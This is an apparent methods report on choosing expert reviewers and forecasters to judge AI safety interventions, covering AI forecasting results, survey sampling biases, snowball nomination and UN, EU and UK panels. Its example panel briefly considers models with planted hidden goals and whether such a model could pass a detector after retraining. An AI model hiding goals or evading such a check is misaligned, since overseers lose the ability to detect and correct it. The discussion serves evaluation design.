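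Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The company says that too many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could be answered from a database, and that the systems may be copying prices from prediction markets.

Direct contests between people and AI systems have had similar results to the benchmark. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat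 every individual AI system.

Judging an intervention takes more than ordinary forecasting. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that they seemed partly to misunderstand the task. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement, think the systems are still behind top superforecasters, and are preparing a better test. They study causal forecasts with the strategy game Freeciv because they can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and see what difference it makes.

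Evidence from economics is more encouraging. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models the plans of 39 studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended, and asked them to predict the effects. Across 3,068 predictions, the models clearly beat both predicting no effect and predicting the average effect from other papers. The models' ranges also contained the true results about as often as the models had predicted. These are causal forecasts, but a study's plan specifies who gets the treatment and what the researchers will measure. No comparable plan exists for a law that companies will try to interpret in their own favour.

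AI systems, like people, have underestimated AI progress, so a foundation can't treat them as an independent check on forecasts of that progress. They also disagree about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%, while the human experts on the institute's panel had said 2% on a similar question. When each model assumed that AI capabilities would grow faster than it expected, its estimate of the risk by 2030 rose, typically by a factor of 1.42. This conditional forecast doesn't measure the benefit of slowing AI down, because fast progress might coincide with other dangers, such as a race between countries, that a slowdown wouldn't remove.

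A foundation can test an AI forecaster on the earlier claims in a chain before relying on it. Developers can show a system only the information available on some past date and ask it about events since then, which nobody can do with a person who has read the news. The foundation could also give the system the same seed questions as its human reviewers. If the system does as well as they do on whether companies will adopt the check, the foundation can use it for that question and free the reviewers for other work. The system has no more of a track record than the reviewers on whether harm would fall.

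## Finding experts through publications

A foundation or legislature that knows which kinds of reviewer it wants still has to find particular people. It starts with a *sampling frame*, the list of people from which it will draw a panel or survey. It can't choose anyone missing from that list, and it may never notice the omission.

*Bibliometric sampling* builds the list from publications, venues or citations. It usually has five steps:

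1. Choose a set of conferences and journals, or keywords to search for in a database of papers.
2. Collect the names of the papers' authors, usually for a recent year.
3. Set a threshold, such as one paper or 1,000 citations.
4. Find an address for each person.
5. Write to everyone, or to a random part of the list if the budget won't cover all of it.

Organisers can do this without knowing the field or anyone in it, and outsiders can check the result by following the same rules. But small changes to the rules can replace most of the people on the list. Suppose a foundation is looking for reviewers for the check for hidden goals, and these seven people are the only candidates:

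| Candidate | Keywords in their papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Theorist who writes about deceptive AI | AI safety | 1,500 |
| Engineer who makes image classifiers more robust | AI safety | 6,000 |
| Student who trains models to hide goals | AI safety, interpretability | 40 |
| Researcher who finds planted goals | interpretability | 300 |
| Researcher who explains the output of medical scanners | interpretability | 4,000 |
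| Security researcher who gets malware past scanners | malware evasion | 2,000 |
| Company engineer who tests models before release | no papers | 0 |

Searching for "AI safety" with a threshold of 100 citations finds the theorist and the image-classifier engineer. Searching for "interpretability" with the same threshold finds two different people, the medical researcher and the person who finds planted goals. Raising the threshold to 1,000 removes the person who finds planted goals, who is probably the best qualified of the seven to judge whether the check would detect anything. Removing the threshold adds the student. Neither keyword finds the security researcher or the company engineer at any threshold, although they know the most about evasion and release decisions.

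### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys built this way come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has questioned AI researchers about the future of the technology four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. To qualify for the 2023 round, a researcher needed only one paper published in 2022, at any of five large AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The table shows how the initial list of names narrowed to completed surveys.

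| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected from papers | about 21,800 | |
| Email address found | 20,066 | 92% |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 92% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 85% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 95% |

The response rate usually given for this survey, 15%, is the 2,778 people who answered as a share of the working addresses. To get even that many responses, the researchers announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders, and tested payment by offering $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The group offered payment answered at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

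The organisers of a 2022 survey invited only a random half of the researchers who had published at two conferences, because they were sharing the addresses with another survey. This made the results less precise but didn't favour any opinion. Bias can still enter when people decide whether to reply.

### Whether the worried answer more often

The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%, and critics suspected that worried researchers were keener to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in reply in October 2025, argues that any such effect is small. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Few people can have left because of the questions, since only 492 opened the survey without answering any, and about 96% of those who saw each ordinary question answered it. In 2022 the organisers also tried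 different logos and affiliations, some linked to AI safety, and saw no systematic difference in response rates.

According to the reply, safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but there were too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them little or very little, the median was still 5%.

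That is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't produce the median, but weaker evidence about the people who didn't reply. AI Impacts shows that the median would be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been the least worried. The same calculation for people who never replied is much less reassuring. About 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The true share could be anywhere from about 9% (0.15 × 58%), if none of the other 85% of researchers would have done so, to about 94%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 2,778 answers can't rule them out, so the defence depends on showing that people's reasons for not replying had little to do with their opinions.

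Some people refuse to take part in surveys because of their opinions. When Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, one conference speaker declined to answer "such a biased questionnaire". The researchers then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, to find out whether they expected advanced machine intelligence later than the respondents did. The three who answered gave dates that didn't suggest this, but three answers are too few to settle the question. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who refused its survey a link to explain why. Of the 12 who used it, two objected to the consequences they expected from such research.

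Grace and colleagues compared the public records of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited. People in Asia answered somewhat less often. Respondents who had earned their first degree there tended to give higher estimates of the risk, so this imbalance probably lowered the survey's overall risk estimates.

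Organisers can partly correct such imbalances by *reweighting*, or counting some answers more than others. Suppose company staff are 30% of the people invited but 18% of those who answer. Each of their answers then counts 30 ÷ 18, or 1.67 times, and everyone else's counts 70 ÷ 82, or 0.85 times. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reweights by field, publications, citations, academic age and previous use of AI, which its researchers knew for everyone they had contacted. Having such records even for people who don't reply is an advantage of a publication-based list. But reweighting assumes that the company staff who answer have similar views to those who don't.

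A foundation with a fixed budget might do better to invite fewer people and try harder to get each of them to answer. AI Impacts spent roughly $100,000 on payments, and suggests that paying some people much more than $50 would help measure the remaining bias. The same money could pay 500 people $200 each. If that persuaded half of 1,000 randomly chosen authors to answer, the ordinary margin of error would grow from about 2 to 4 percentage points, but the worst-case range in the example above would shrink from 9–94% to 29–79%. Nobody knows whether $200 would be enough. A vague invitation is not enough. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used a neutral one with a similar list of conference authors, and only 6.2% of the researchers who received it took part.

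### AI authors as judges of interventions

Even if everyone responded, a survey of people who publish AI papers would give a foundation the opinions of a different group from people who can judge a safety measure. In the AI Impacts survey, only a tenth of respondents had thought a great deal about the social impacts of advanced AI. This is the best defense against the charge of bias, because so few enthusiasts can't have swung the result, but it also means that most of the others have no special knowledge of how to reduce the harm. Field's survey likewise found that many AI experts were unfamiliar with basic ideas in alignment research.

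In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it does now. A legislature could cite this as evidence that concern is widespread among AI researchers. It couldn't infer that they support any particular measure, let alone that the measure would work, because AI Impacts didn't design its surveys to judge interventions.

The list is still useful for recruiting. A foundation could send a few seed questions about planted goals to several thousand authors and invite those who did best to review the check. Most would ignore the questions or answer them badly, but the foundation might find capable people unknown to alignment researchers.

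### Fifty-three people and 105 research areas

*Expert Survey*, the 2025 study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, used a much narrower frame. O'Brien, Dolan and their colleagues divided the subject into 105 research areas, with advice from about 15 experts, and chose key papers as examples of each. They then invited the papers' first authors and some co-authors, and filled gaps with further searches and experts' suggestions. Everyone on such a list has probably done relevant work, but who is on it depends largely on how the organisers divide up the field. If they overlook an area, they won't choose papers from it or invite the people who wrote them.

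One survey went to 515 people, and 53 answered, or about 10%. Respondents chose their subjects and rated areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance in reducing severe harm and for tractability (whether $10 million over two years would produce significant progress). Each area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings. Respondents made 546 assessments, about ten per person but only five per area.

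With so few ratings, one person can change the ranking. The top area, forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, had four ratings for tractability but only three for importance, all of them 5. A fourth importance rating of 3 would have lowered the average to 4.5 and moved the area from first place to a tie for fourth.

For some areas the study also reports how much the ratings varied, which allows a rough 95% range for the average:

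average ± t × √(variance ÷ number of ratings)

Here t is a multiplier that grows as the number of ratings falls. It is about 2.1 for 16 ratings and 2.4 for seven.

| Research area | Ratings | Average importance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting abilities that a model hides or nobody has measured | 16 | 4.38 | 4.0–4.7 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.1–5.0 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 8 | 4.38 | 3.8–5.0 |
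| Analysing features and circuits inside networks | 7 | 3.43 | 1.8–5.0 |
| Working out what incentives a system's design creates | 10 | 2.90 | 2.0–3.8 |

A foundation could reasonably conclude that these experts consider detecting hidden abilities more important than studying incentives, because the two ranges don't overlap. It couldn't conclude much about features and circuits, which a check for hidden goals might well depend on, because the range there runs from below "disagree" to "strongly agree". It also couldn't say that monitoring agents is more important than detecting hidden abilities, even though monitoring has the higher average.

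The ranges are also too optimistic, because they treat the respondents as a random sample of experts. Respondents chose which subjects to rate and may have favoured their own work. Favouritism can't explain all the ratings, since the few people who rated some theoretical topics gave them low marks for importance. Because the survey was anonymous, the organisers couldn't check for favouritism or for answers from people who used a forwarded link.

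Twenty-nine areas got too few ratings to analyse. They included auditing and everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, although the organisers had spread their invitations fairly evenly. The organisers had left out governance from the start, so the survey can't help a legislature considering the reporting rule.

If ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, an area needs about 18 of them to reduce the margin of error to half a point. Getting that many for each of 105 areas would take nearly 1,900 invitations, at ten ratings per person and a 10% response rate. The same 546 assessments could cover 30 areas with 18 ratings each. A foundation judging one proposal should ask everyone about only the five or so links in that proposal.

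### A list of conference attendees

Organisers can reach some people who publish little by starting with an event's attendees. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which brings together technical researchers, social scientists, philosophers and policy specialists. They contacted attendees who had at least one published paper or a senior post in a relevant organisation. They also advertised on social media and searched Google Scholar for people who had written influential papers, particularly in subjects with few respondents.

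Of their 93 respondents, 25 (27%) worked mainly on governance. In the research priorities survey, only 7% of those who described their background gave public policy or governance as their main expertise. The alternative threshold, a senior post, probably helped raise the 27% figure, since some policy staff seldom write papers.

The attendance list also had gaps. About 71% of respondents worked or studied in universities, while seven came from industry and two from government. More than nine in ten were in North America or Europe, and a third had no more than two years' experience in the field. People are more likely to attend conferences if they have travel money and an employer who lets them go. For the part of the sample recruited through open advertising, there is no fixed list of people invited, so nobody can calculate a response rate or compare respondents with non-respondents.

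Bo and colleagues' results show why the mix of people on a list matters. They asked how useful different research methods would be for tackling various AI risks. For serious risks that already exist, social scientists and others who study AI's effects on people rated research with human participants 0.74 points more useful than other methods, on a five-point scale. Technical researchers also favored it, but by 0.32 points less. A foundation that chose its reviewers only from technical papers might therefore undervalue a study of how release staff respond to a bad result.

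### Whom publication counts miss and overcount

Company staff are the most serious omission, because they know most about adoption and release decisions. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the AI Impacts team thought its fourth survey, sent out in December 2024, probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. Those on the list also tend not to answer. If, for example, half of the relevant company staff publish nothing at these venues and the rest answer 60% as often as other people, the organisers hear from company staff at only 30% of the normal rate.

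Conference lists also miss people who argue about alignment mainly on online forums, where much of the work on eliciting latent knowledge appeared. An official who reads incident reports may never write a paper, and a lawyer who studies reporting duties probably publishes in law journals. Lists also go out of date, so they miss newcomers. The 2024 survey invited people who had published in 2023, and its results came out in September 2026, so nobody who entered the field in the previous two and a half years could take part. Lists can also include the wrong people. The survey's organisers received 2,052 responses but kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

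Organisers over-represent prolific authors if they draw papers at random instead of people. Someone with ten papers is about ten times as likely to be selected as someone with one, even if they contributed little to most of them. Citation thresholds favour people with long careers and those in large or fashionable subfields. Bo and colleagues also cite evidence that industry papers tend to get more citations than university papers.

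DellaVigna and Pope found that highly cited academics were no better than less cited ones at predicting experimental results. Highly cited authors also reply less often, so raising the citation threshold gives organisers a shorter list and a lower response rate without a clear gain in accuracy. Organisers would do better to set a low threshold and then test the people who reply.

Organisers should take their keywords from the links of the claim chain, because searching by the name of the field misses too many people. For the check, they should search for "backdoor detection" and "malware evasion" as well as "interpretability". For the reporting rule, they could search for work on near misses in aviation and late notification of data breaches. They could add people from lists that don't depend on papers, such as the investigators named in official accident reports and the witnesses who testified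 on California's and New York's laws. Someone like the company engineer in the example probably won't appear in any of these sources, so organisers will have to ask a person who has worked with that engineer.

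## Snowball sampling and nomination

*Snowball sampling* finds people through those who know them. Organisers start with a few people, called seeds, and ask each one to name others who understand the subject. The people they name form the first wave. The organisers ask them for more names, and carry on until they have enough people or stop hearing new names.

Kirchherr and Charles (2018) explain in *Enhancing the sample diversity of snowball samples* that researchers often use snowball sampling when they can't construct a sampling frame. It is common in studies of people who don't want to be found, such as users of illegal drugs. AI safety reviewers aren't hiding, but no register lists them as one does doctors, and companies seldom name the staff who decide whether to release a model.

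A referral also makes people more likely to respond. Kirchherr and Charles used snowball sampling to study disputes over dams in Southeast Asia, where activists, governments and construction companies distrust one another. Of the people they approached through a referral, 62% gave an interview, compared with 25% of those they contacted without one. In the private sector, the gap was 52 percentage points. A foundation that writes without an introduction to AI company staff who work on releases should probably expect a similarly low response rate.

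In snowball sampling, people with few contacts are less likely to be named, and the sample tends to resemble the people it started with.

### Two camps that prefer their own members

Suppose a field has two camps. When organisers ask members of camp A for names, 90% of the people they name also belong to camp A. Members of camp B name their own side 70% of the time and camp A the other 30%. If camp A makes up a share x of one wave, its share of the next is:

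next share = 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.6x

The table shows camp A's share of each wave for three choices of seeds.

| Seeds | First wave | Second wave | Third wave | After many waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from camp A | 90% | 84% | 80% | 75% |
| All from camp B | 30% | 48% | 59% | 75% |
| Half from each | 60% | 66% | 70% | 75% |

With each wave, camp A's share moves two fifths of the way to 75%. In the third wave, the choice of seeds still changes that share by more than 20 points. The difference is larger in the sample as a whole, because it includes the early waves. If everyone names three new people, the seeds and three waves together are 82% camp A when the sample starts in camp A and 53% when it starts in camp B.

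The 75% depends only on who names whom, as standing did in the earlier example of two schools that praise each other, so it would be the same whether Camp A made up half of the field or a fifth. Adding waves therefore makes a sample less dependent on its seeds but not necessarily more accurate. If the camps were the same size, a sample that began with equal numbers from each would become less accurate with every wave.

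But 75% could also be correct. Suppose camp A is three quarters of the field, and members of both camps reserve 60% of their nominations for their own side and spread the rest across the field in proportion to the camps' sizes. Camp A would give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 90% of its nominations to its own members, and camp B would give 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% to its own. An evenly divided field would produce the same two figures if camp A reserved 80% of its nominations and camp B only 40%. Organisers can't tell from the nominations which of these fields they are sampling, so they need other evidence of the camps' sizes, such as counts of authors or staff.

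The calculation also assumes that neither camp runs out of people. In an evenly divided field of 100, organisers who recruit 80 people can't get 60 of them from camp A, because it has only 50 members. One form of referral sampling uses statistical formulas to estimate the make-up of a whole population. The formulas assume that researchers can draw the same person more than once, and *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009) shows that this can cause substantial bias when the sample includes much of a small population. The number of people who work on hidden goals may well be that small, and if so, a foundation would do better to approach all of them than to estimate anything from a sample.

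Snowball sampling won't reach a group that no participant names, no matter how many waves it includes. If alignment researchers don't know anyone who investigates aviation accidents, a snowball that starts with them won't find an investigator.

### A snowball of China specialists

In *China Watchers*, Keller, Dornschneider-Elkink and Tung (2025) used snowball sampling to try to list the world's experts on contemporary Chinese politics, including those outside universities and the English-speaking world. They started in 2019 with 43 people they had chosen themselves and asked each respondent to name 10 to 20 others. By March 2024 they had 2,200 names from 6,869 nominations, and about 29% of the people they had contacted had replied.

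Of the experts named by respondents in the United States, 78% also worked there. Respondents in mainland China named people in mainland China 51% of the time and people in the United States 31% of the time. About 30% of everyone on the list worked in the United States, but academics there made up a larger share of the 20 and the 100 most-nominated people. A funder that filled a panel from the top of the list would therefore get a more American and more academic group than one that picked names at random.

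After the fourth wave, Keller and colleagues found less than 10% turnover in the list of most-nominated experts, whether they looked at the top 10 or the top 500. Such stability doesn't show that organisers have found the right people, because the two-camp example also stabilises, at 75%, even when camp A is a small minority.

Keller and colleagues then used two open letters from 2019 on American policy towards China to check whether people who nominated each other also held similar opinions. The list included 43 of the roughly 100 people who had signed a conciliatory letter, but only nine of the roughly 140 who had signed a hawkish one. Two of the nine had neither nominated nor been nominated by anyone else in the United States, and the other seven formed a tight cluster barely connected to the rest. Of the 16 people who had nominated any of the nine, only four worked in the United States,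 and one of them was also a hawk.

The hawks look like a camp that the field's central figures refuse to nominate. But the hawkish letter's signatories included many current and former members of the US Army and one self-described painter, and only one of the nine hawks on the list claimed expertise in contemporary Chinese politics. The snowball sample may have correctly identified who belongs to the field. It may also have left people out because of their views, even though American policy was moving in their direction.

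If alignment researchers seldom nominate people who think the danger of catastrophe is exaggerated, the reason could be that those people know less about alignment or that they disagree with the nominators. A funder can find out which by recruiting a few of them directly and asking them the same seed questions as everyone else.

### Better starting points and better questions

The simplest correction is to start from varied seeds. One researcher on the dam project had a background in the private sector, and 47% of the interviews that grew from their contacts were with private companies. Another was closest to local campaign groups, which accounted for 57% of the interviews that grew from that researcher's contacts. Interviews that began with cold calls didn't lean clearly towards any group. A foundation could likewise combine its staff's contacts with people it finds in accident reports,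 court records or company websites and approaches without an introduction.

Extra waves of referrals helped less. Kirchherr and Charles interviewed nine dam developers, the group they had expected to be hardest to reach. Seven of these interviews came at the start or in the first wave and two in the second, although a fifth of all the project's interviews came after that. Seven of the nine followed a conversation in person, and no telephone interview led to a developer. One reminder to 28 people who hadn't answered produced ten more interviews, but writing to seven people a third time produced none. These are small numbers from one unusual industry, but they suggest that a foundation with a limited budget should spend it on meeting a few well-placed company staff instead of following referrals through many waves.

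A limit on nominations prevents one person from filling the panel with their contacts. Suppose a seed from camp A names 20 people and a seed from camp B names three. With the naming habits in the earlier example, camp A would make up about 82% of the first wave. If each seed may name only three people, camp A's expected share falls to 60%. *Expert identification & selection protocol* sets this limit. Under the protocol, organisers also go through the people identified in alphabetical order of surname, inviting them until they fill a quota. Alphabetical order doesn't favour famous people, but it favours those whose surnames come early in the alphabet, and a random order would favour neither group.

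Organisers can also change what they ask for. Suppose they ask each person to name one respected colleague and one strong critic of their own views. People name colleagues as before, but 80% of the critics they name belong to the other camp. The chance that a nominee belongs to camp A is then:

from a member of camp A: ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.2 = 55%
from a member of camp B: ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.8 = 55%

Camp A's share is now 55% from the first wave onwards, whichever camp the seeds came from. The real effect would probably be smaller and less tidy, because some people will name a critic who is easy to answer and others will name a friend who disagrees with them about a detail. Asking for "the critic who has come closest to changing your mind" might reduce both problems.

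Keller and colleagues similarly asked respondents for "dark-horse" experts whom others were less likely to mention. Women made up 31.5% of these nominees, compared with 25.7% of the whole list. Changing the question helped a little, but respondents could still name only people they had heard of.

### Counting nominations that are independent

A person nominated by many people is probably better known than a person nominated by one. Surveys of experts usually rely on a few respondents, who may not be representative. In *Peer Esteem Snowballing* (2009), Christopoulos finds respondents through peer nominations, drawing on methods that network researchers developed for hidden populations. Christopoulos argues that when the whole group of experts is small, organisers can be confident of reaching a sizeable share of it this way, but they can't robustly measure how reliable the results are.

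Peer esteem has the weaknesses of any reputation, and simply counting nominations adds another, because connected nominators may be repeating one judgement. Goldman makes the same point about repeated testimony. Suppose five people nominate one candidate, but all five work in the same laboratory and learned about the candidate from its director. Another candidate has three nominators, one each from a university, a security company and a regulator. The first candidate has more nominations, but if the organisers count each group of connected nominators once, the second leads by three to one. This count better reflects how many separate judgements support each candidate.

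Organisers can make this correction only if they record who named whom. Okoli and Pawlowski (2004), in *The Delphi Method as a Research Tool*, include such a record in a procedure for choosing experts, which they illustrate with a planned study of online commerce in sub-Saharan Africa. Its main tool is a "knowledge resource nomination worksheet", and the procedure has five steps:

1. List the kinds of expert the study needs, the organisations where they work and the publications they write for. Don't write down any names yet.
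2. Fill in names under each heading, starting with personal contacts and then searching the organisations and publications.
3. Ask these people for more names and for details of everyone's qualifications, without inviting anyone to take part.
4. Sort the candidates by kind. Each organiser ranks them separately, and the organisers then reconcile their rankings.
5. Invite people in order of rank until each panel has 10 to 18 members.

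The first step matters most because it makes gaps visible. Okoli and Pawlowski wanted academics, business people, government officials and staff of non-governmental organisations. If the officials' column had stayed empty, they would have known that officials were missing, whereas with a snowball sample they could have missed officials without noticing. A foundation reviewing the check for hidden goals could head one column "people who have delayed a release because of a test result" and keep looking for names until the column was filled.

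Waiting until the third step is over before inviting anyone may also make people more candid about who is good, because they aren't choosing their own future colleagues on a panel.

The ranking step is weaker because Okoli and Pawlowski would compare candidates by measures such as publications and years of practice, which Burgman and colleagues consider poor guides to accuracy. A funder could use the ranking only to decide whom to approach first, then use answers to seed questions to choose among those who reply.

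Okoli and Pawlowski suggest pooling everyone's ideas at the start, because mixed groups are more creative, and then having each kind of expert rank the ideas in a separate panel, because similar people agree more easily. A funder should give less weight to agreement that comes this easily, but separate panels would let it see whether, for example, officials and academics both favor a measure or only the academics do.

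### The 2026 Delphi study and people who nominate themselves

The survey of 272 experts on AI risks by Saeri and colleagues was a *Delphi study*, the name for an anonymous survey in repeated rounds like theirs. It combined several ways of finding people. The organisers recruited through four channels:

- direct invitations to people in a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals
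- snowball sampling, in which participants nominated colleagues
- a public form on which people could nominate themselves
- targeted outreach through professional networks

The organisers could track responses only for the database and the snowball. They invited 826 people through these two channels, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Up to 109 of the 272 participants (40%) may have come through the public form or the outreach. Nobody can calculate a response rate for them because there is no count of people who saw the form and ignored it.

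Self-nomination can reach people whom nobody else would name, such as an engineer at a small company or a researcher in a country with few AI conferences. It also attracts people who care strongly about the subject. Suppose 10% of a field is very worried about AI and 30% of these people put themselves forward, while only 5% of everyone else does. The worried then make up 40% of the volunteers:

0.10 × 0.30 ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.40

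Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who nominate themselves for expert surveys may be systematically more concerned than others. Checking qualifications doesn't correct this bias if the more concerned experts are as well qualified as the rest. Organisers can look for it by recording how each participant was recruited and comparing answers across channels. If volunteers and invited experts give similar answers, self-nomination has probably introduced little bias.

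To take part in the study, people needed either two years' experience in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk, which could be journal papers, policy documents or widely used preprints. Of the 272 participants, 228 met both conditions, 41 had only the experience and three had only the research. Requiring research contributions would have excluded 15% of the panel, and requiring experience would have excluded about 1%.

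The rule probably helped bring in people who don't write papers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists staff from financial companies, government AI safety institutes and national governments among the participants. However, over two thirds of those who gave an employer worked at universities or other research organisations. Twelve participants worked for governments and nine for companies that develop the most advanced AI. The relevant roles were all in AI, such as a post at an AI laboratory or a government AI agency, so someone who had run an aviation reporting scheme for 20 years would have needed three contributions on AI risk to qualify.

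Participants then chose which of 24 risks they knew enough about to rate. This was meant to keep people within their own subjects, but nobody tested their knowledge. The average participant claimed expertise in about eight risks. "Lack of transparency or interpretability" had 163 self-declared experts, or 60% of the panel. Environmental harm had the fewest, with 34.

Letting people choose which risks to rate can make a risk look worse if they picked their speciality because the danger worried them, as many alignment researchers did. Environmental harm was one of only five risks that raters still gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe in the scenario with mitigations. The 34 people who rated it may have known things that the other participants didn't, or they may have been unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may be more concerned about their own areas.

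The study allows a rough comparison between self-declared experts and the whole panel, because every participant also picked the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on this question but 20th when self-declared experts rated severity. The specialists seem to have been less worried than the panel as a whole, which goes against the idea that letting people choose their own subjects always inflates the ratings. But concern and severity are different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise. A later study could also ask a few randomly chosen non-specialists to rate the severity of each risk.

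A foundation should let reviewers decline questions but not certify their own expertise. An interpretability researcher who says "I don't know how companies decide on releases" gives useful information, but one who claims to know should first answer the seed questions on release decisions.

### Panels that institutions appoint

Governments and international bodies usually need a panel that others will accept as fair, so they publish rules for choosing its members. Three recent examples balance breadth, specialist knowledge and independence in different ways.

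The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. The panel was to have 40 members, serving in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General would recommend them after an open call, and the General Assembly would appoint them. The criteria were outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible. More than 2,600 people applied. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

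The nationality limit means the panel must include people from at least 20 countries. This prevents the concentration that Keller and colleagues found, but it also restricts how many specialists the panel can have in subjects dominated by researchers from a few countries. The trade-off is reasonable for the UN because the panel's job is to summarise evidence for every government, not to recommend particular policies. But if the three people best at finding hidden goals were from the same country, a foundation that used this rule to choose reviewers for the check for hidden goals could appoint only two of them.

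The vote also shows that a formal procedure can come close to what Nguyen calls a public licence, a way of identifying experts that all sides accept. Nearly every government that voted accepted the list, but the government of the country with the largest number of leading AI companies did not.

The resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. A tie to a company's donor is less direct than a salary from the company, and it doesn't show that anyone changed a judgement, but a form that asks only about employers could easily miss it. Excluding everyone with such a tie would rule out many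 people in AI safety, where much of the money comes from a few sources. A funder could instead ask members to list their major grants from the past few years and have people with other sources of income judge the questions in which those donors have a stake.

The European Union's AI Act is stricter about ties to companies. It provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise on enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models. The panel can also alert the EU's AI Office to a model that may pose a serious risk. The European Commission invited experts to apply and selects the members itself. Under Article 68, members need scientific or technical expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Commission must also ensure fair representation of genders and regions, and each member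 has to publish a declaration of interests.

The panel's warnings could lead to action against a provider, so it is sensible to require its members to be independent of every provider. This rule excludes current company staff, though the panel can still question them as witnesses. How many others it excludes depends on how strictly the Commission interprets "independence", since a professor may have a grant from a company, free access to its models or former students on its staff.

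The UK's Alignment Project has a task closer to the foundation's, because its advisers and reviewers help judge funding proposals. The government's AI Security Institute launched the project in July 2025 to fund alignment research. It doesn't need to represent countries, so it can seek breadth across disciplines. Its advisory board includes the machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the theoretical computer scientist Andrea Lincoln. The project also invites proposals from fields such as economics and cognitive science, so it has reason to look for reviewers beyond the alignment researchers who already know one another. But an eminent board is chosen largely by reputation, and a reputation in cryptography is only indirect evidence that someone can tell which alignment proposals will work.

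Anthropic was among the project's first funders, and OpenAI joined in February 2026. Kolter has sat on OpenAI's board since 2024. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence how the project selects research. Such a promise is easier to believe if outsiders can check it, for example if the fund publishes which reviewers recused themselves from which applications. If a proposal could delay a funder's releases, as the check for hidden goals could, a foundation should have reviewers score it before they learn which companies are helping to pay for it.

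## Putting a panel together for two example interventions

A foundation can find names through publications, referrals and nominations, but it still has to decide who answers which question. It could assign each claim in the chain of reasoning behind an intervention to people who have had feedback on something similar, without asking any specialist for an overall verdict.

### A panel for the check for hidden goals

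The foundation could recruit 13 people for this panel. Ten would be specialists: three interpretability researchers, a machine-learning researcher from outside AI safety, two security engineers, two people who have negotiated outside access to unreleased models, and two former release staff. They would answer only the questions the table assigns to them. The other three would be forecasters with good tournament records, who would answer every question because someone has to estimate the whole chain. They would answer twice, before and after seeing the specialists' answers.

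| Link | Specialists | How to find them | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the check detect what it should? | Interpretability researchers from at least two schools; the machine-learning researcher | Publication search with a low citation threshold, then seed questions on planted goals | The team has two weeks with a leading model from next year. How likely is it to find a planted goal? A goal that nobody planted? |
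| Would developers adopt it? | People who have negotiated access | Referrals, with at most three names from each person | How many of the ten largest developers would give the team this access within a year? |
| Could someone evade it? | Security engineers; one interpretability researcher | Search for work on malware evasion; ask researchers to name their strongest critic | A company can run the detector as often as it likes. How likely is a model with a planted goal to pass after retraining? |
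| Would it change a release decision? | Former release staff | Introductions in person | Of the developers that would adopt the check on these terms, what share would delay a release by a month after a bad result? |
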